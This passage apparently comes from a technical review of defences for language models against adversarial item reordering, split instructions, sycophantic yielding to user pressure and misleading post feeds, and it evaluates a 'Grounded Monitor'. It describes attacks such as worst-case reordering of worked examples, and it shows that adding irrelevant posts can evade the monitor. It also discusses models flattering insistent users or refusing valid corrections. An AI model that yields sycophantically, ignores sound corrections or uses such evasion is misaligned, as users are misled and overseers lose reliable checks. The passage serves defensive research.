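Correcting for a position preference failed because the preference varied from question to question. This fits the earlier evidence that position bias has no fixed direction, so a developer can't measure the bias once and subtract it.

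Averaging helped less as the number of options grew. On one test, averaging over eight orders left a loss of 0.1 points with four options and 2.8 points with 60. Shortlisting removed the order effect entirely, but with 151 options, the slowest 5% of requests took more than 4.2 seconds, compared with 0.046 seconds for the undefended model.

Tree attention is similar to the converted language model. Each option can attend to the question and to its own earlier words, but not to the other options, and all the options start from the same position number. The model then chooses using a final token that attends to everything. When the options could not attend to the question, accuracy on questions such as "Which of these is *not* a mammal?" was only 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

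The trained version of tree attention matched the undefended model's average accuracy, but each training step took about 20% longer, and the trained version responded more slowly to requests with long documents. Tree attention's guarantee covers every order. Liu and colleagues tested only as many orders as each question had options, so an attacker with more attempts could do more damage to the undefended model than the table shows.

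A larger version with tree attention scored 74.3% in every order, while d3-mini, a model of similar size without tree attention, averaged 78.9% and fell to 72.7% in the worst order. d3-mini is therefore the better choice if the order is effectively random, but it has no clear advantage against an attacker who can choose the order.

### Training for consistency

A developer can keep the ordinary design and train the model to give the same answer in every order. The obvious method, adding reordered copies of the training questions, achieves little. It lowered the worst-order loss by less than a point in the comparison above. In *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, it lowered the flip rate from 13.6% to 13.1%.

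Penalising inconsistent answers directly seems to work better. A permutation-consistency loss adds a penalty during training whenever the model's answers to two orders of the same question differ. The average flip rate in *Zuse* was 6.4% over twelve training runs without the penalty and 4.5% over eight runs with it. The two groups also used different training data, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) limited its training data to questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered inconsistently when the order changed.

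*PEARL* (2025) goes further by training the model on the worst orders. A second network proposes orders of the worked examples that make the model fail, the model trains on them, and the process repeats. An attack that only reordered worked examples succeeded nearly 80% of the time against Llama 3. Even with more examples and longer prompts than the model had trained on, the training improved performance by up to 40%. Unlike a change of design, though, this training can't guarantee that no harmful order remains.

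### Managing the conversation

When a task arrives over several turns, the system can't simply shuffle the messages, because the model has already replied to some of them. The system can still change what is in the context when the model answers.

The simplest defence is to restate the task. The system repeats in one message everything the user has asked for before giving the final answer, or it keeps a running restatement and adds to it at every turn. Either way, the model's earlier replies remain in the context. Starting a new conversation removes them, along with any useful work they contain. Deleting only the replies also loses that work, which is why it lowered programming scores in Li and colleagues' experiments, though it helped on some other tasks.

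*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) adds relevance scores to the restatement. The method needs no training and scores each of the user's messages by how close its meaning is to a description of the goal (weight 0.6), how many words the two share (0.2), and how near the message is to the middle of the conversation (0.2). The last part is meant to counteract models' tendency to neglect the middle. At the final turn, the model receives the whole history, with a cumulative score and a label of "confirmed" or "uncertain" for each message.

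On maths, programming and software-tool tasks, this method beat an ordinary conversation in all nine combinations of model and task, by up to 37.7%, and made results more reliable in seven. Restating the task without the scores might have helped as much, so these comparisons don't show that the scores are useful.

The method's scores can be misleading. In one example, a user asks what percentage of a dance class chose hip-hop, then gives the size of the class and the shares who chose other styles. The last message says everyone else chose hip-hop. The method labels both the question and the last message "uncertain", even though the answer depends on the fact stated in the last message. The label reflects how relevant a message seems, not how likely it is to be true. The cumulative score is also misleading because it adds up the relevance of a message and everything after it, so early messages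 tend to get high scores whatever they contain.

The method also depends on knowing which turn is the last. A test can specify this, but in a real conversation the user can always add another requirement.

Training can address the model's earlier replies without deleting them. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, let a model work through split instructions and write its own replies, including bad ones. For each reply before the last, they compared two sets of probabilities for its tokens:

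- those the model gave with the full conversation in its context
- those a slowly updated copy of the model gave with only the user's messages in its context

Training then moved the first set of probabilities towards the second. In the snowball problem, the copy has the user's facts but not the model's early guess of three hours, so training towards the copy's probabilities teaches the model to rely less on what it has already said.

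The copy also received the complete instruction in one piece, but only for the final answer, because providing it earlier could have taught the model to answer before it had all the facts. The researchers also gave less weight to replies to which the copy assigned a very low probability, since these provided a less reliable signal.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on split instructions from 52.8% to 66.1%, or from 66.5% to 84.1% of its accuracy on complete instructions. This removed about half of the gap between the two. Accuracy on complete instructions changed by at most 2.3 points on any task.

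This result is better than the one Li and colleagues got by deleting replies, though they used a different model and a different mix of tasks. The training adds no computation when the model answers, and the model keeps access to its earlier drafts. Most of the effort goes into preparing the data, because each task needs both a complete and a split version. The training used about 6,400 examples for each of four kinds of task. All had answers that a program could check, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for advice or open-ended writing.

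### Resisting pressure without ignoring corrections

None of these conversation methods targets a user who keeps insisting on something false. One option that only requires changing the prompt is third-person prompting, in which the instructions describe the model as a named person instead of addressing it as "you". Hong and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in SYCON-Bench's debate conversations.

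That figure is the largest reduction, not a typical one. The user in those debates never gives a reason, so any prompt that makes a model hold its position more firmly also scores better on the test, even one that would make the model dismiss good arguments.

Consistency training carries the same risk. Developers record the model's answer to a question, add a user's opinion or objection, and train the model to give the original answer again. The penalty for disagreeing between orders works on the same principle, but an objection, unlike a new order of exchangeable items, can contain information that should change the answer.

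The earlier model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both users object to the same 18 of its 20 wrong answers, but the less knowledgeable user also objects to 24 of its right answers, while the more knowledgeable user objects to only 8. In this example, both users supply the correct answer whenever they object to a wrong one.

| Model's policy | Correct answers with the less knowledgeable user | Correct answers with the more knowledgeable user |
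|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 80 | 80 |
| Always accepts the objection | 74 | 90 |
| Accepts only the second user's objections | 80 | 90 |

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on a test of sycophancy, but it would lose ten correct answers with the second user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns of this problem in its title. To avoid it, developers need to train the model both on conversations in which the user only insists, where it should keep its answer, and on conversations in which the user provides good evidence, where it should change it. They should report how often the model changes its answer in each kind of conversation, because a low overall rate can hide the rejection of correct suggestions, as it did with Claude Opus 5.

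### Checking whether the evidence supports the claim

The defences so far do little against a feed of true posts that suggests a false conclusion. An order-invariant model could still reach that conclusion whatever order the posts came in, and defences against pressure don't apply because nobody is pressuring the model. Hu and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which checks whether any post directly establishes the conclusion.

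GPT-4.1-mini gives every post in the feed one of four labels. The examples below are invented posts about the claim that Ahmed Merabet was the first person killed in the Charlie Hebdo attack.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | If accurate, the post alone makes the claim true | "Police confirm that Merabet was the first to die." |
| Abductive | The post makes the claim more plausible but doesn't establish it | "Merabet was on duty outside when the attack began." |
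| Undermines | The post is evidence against the claim | "The gunmen killed several people before they met Merabet." |
| Irrelevant | The post has no bearing on the claim | "Several streets in the area remain closed." |

The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim, which the researchers call its salience:

salience = (grounds + abductive − undermines) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

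The salience is limited to the range 0 to 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the salience is at least 0.5 and no post has the label "grounds". For example, the denominator for a feed of seven posts is 4. If five of the posts are abductive and two are irrelevant, the result is 5/4, so the salience is 1 and the monitor raises an alarm. Two abductive posts would be enough if none of the others undermined the claim.

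The order of the posts has little effect on this check because the classifier evaluates each post separately and uses earlier ones only to work out references, such as who "he" is.

### How good is the monitor?

The monitor flagged 144 of 158 misleading feeds (91.1%) and 7 of 158 comparison feeds, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The comparison feeds contained randomly chosen posts about the same event in chronological order. Few of them had much to do with the claim, and their average salience was only 0.09, compared with 0.90 for the misleading feeds. This made the test easy. It shows that the monitor can recognise a feed that promotes a particular claim.

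The monitor often raises false alarms when feeds promote true claims as strongly as false ones. The researchers used the same procedure to write feeds for 80 true claims, and the monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of them. The other 61.2% would trigger an alarm if their salience was at least 0.5. The average salience of all 80 was 0.889, so at most 22% can have been below 0.5. The monitor must therefore have raised false alarms for between 39% and 61% of the true claims, roughly ten times the rate for the chronological feeds.

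The rule itself causes some of these alarms. Two posts that give a plane's altitude at times a minute apart can together prove that it descended rapidly, but neither proves it alone, so the monitor labels both "abductive" and may raise an alarm. The posts about true claims may also have been vague, because the procedure used to write them was designed to suggest a claim rather than prove it.

The researchers next tested whether the monitor improved the decisions of four open-weight models. When it raised an alarm, they warned the model that no post established the claim and told it to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" if the posts only suggested it. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original feeds and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with feeds that used fictional names.

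These gains are less impressive because a model could score 66.4% by never accepting a claim. There were 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and a decision counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim or didn't accept a rumour, with "uncertain" counted as not accepting. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names, only 2 to 10 points above that. All four scored lower on the original feeds, so at least one was less than 2 points above 66.4% there and may have been below it.

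More caution alone can produce a gain of this size. Suppose a model accepts 60% of the rumours and 90% of the true claims before the warnings, and 20% and 50% after them. Its accuracy rises by 13 points, from 56.8% to 69.9%. Yet it is no better at telling the two apart, because both acceptance rates fell by 40 points. If rumours and true claims counted equally, its accuracy would be 65% both times.

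The alarm partly distinguishes rumours from true claims, since it went off for 91% of the rumours and at most 61% of the true claims. An agent that rejected every claim with an alarm and accepted all the others would score at least 73.5% on the original feeds. But the models were given the option to answer "uncertain" at the same time as the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A fairer test would offer that option in every condition, compare the monitor's warnings with an identical warning on every feed, and report results for rumours and true claims separately.

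Using the monitor in practice raises two further problems. First, it must be given a claim to check. The researchers supplied the claim in the experiments, but a real system would have to take it from the agent's own draft conclusion. Second, an attacker could dilute the feed. Adding 14 irrelevant posts to the seven-post feed with five abductive posts would reduce its salience to 5/11, or 0.45, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. The extra posts might also make the feed less persuasive, but only a test against an attacker who knows the rule would show which effect is stronger.

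For now, the monitor is better suited to flagging claims for review than to rejecting them. It requires one extra model call per post, which is manageable for a short feed, but the reviewer would see many true claims flagged.

### Which defence fits which problem

The table includes two defences from the discussion of unsafe actions, the single safe example and monitoring of the whole conversation.

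| Problem | Defence | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker chooses the order of exchangeable items | Sort or shuffle them | Almost none | The model's position bias |
| The answer varies with the order | Average over sampled orders | One run per order | Errors that occur in every order |
| The answer varies with the order, and the worst case matters | Order-invariant design | Usually retraining, and marking which items form a set | Untested on evidence whose parts refer to each other |
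| A task arrives in pieces | Restate it before the final answer | A longer prompt | The influence of earlier replies |
| The model builds on its own mistakes | Delete its replies, or train on cleaned histories | Lost drafts, or paired training data | About half the gap in Zheng and colleagues' test |
| A user insists without giving evidence | Third-person prompting or consistency training | Possible stubbornness | Telling pressure from valid correction |
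| True statements suggest a false claim | Grounded Monitor | One model call per post, and many false alarms | Diluted feeds, and true claims that need several posts |
| Examples in the prompt teach unsafe behaviour | A safe example at the end | Slightly more unnecessary refusals | Attackers who adapt to it |
| Harmless-looking requests add up to harm | Monitor the whole conversation | False alarms and early interruptions | Instructions hidden in other material, for some monitors |
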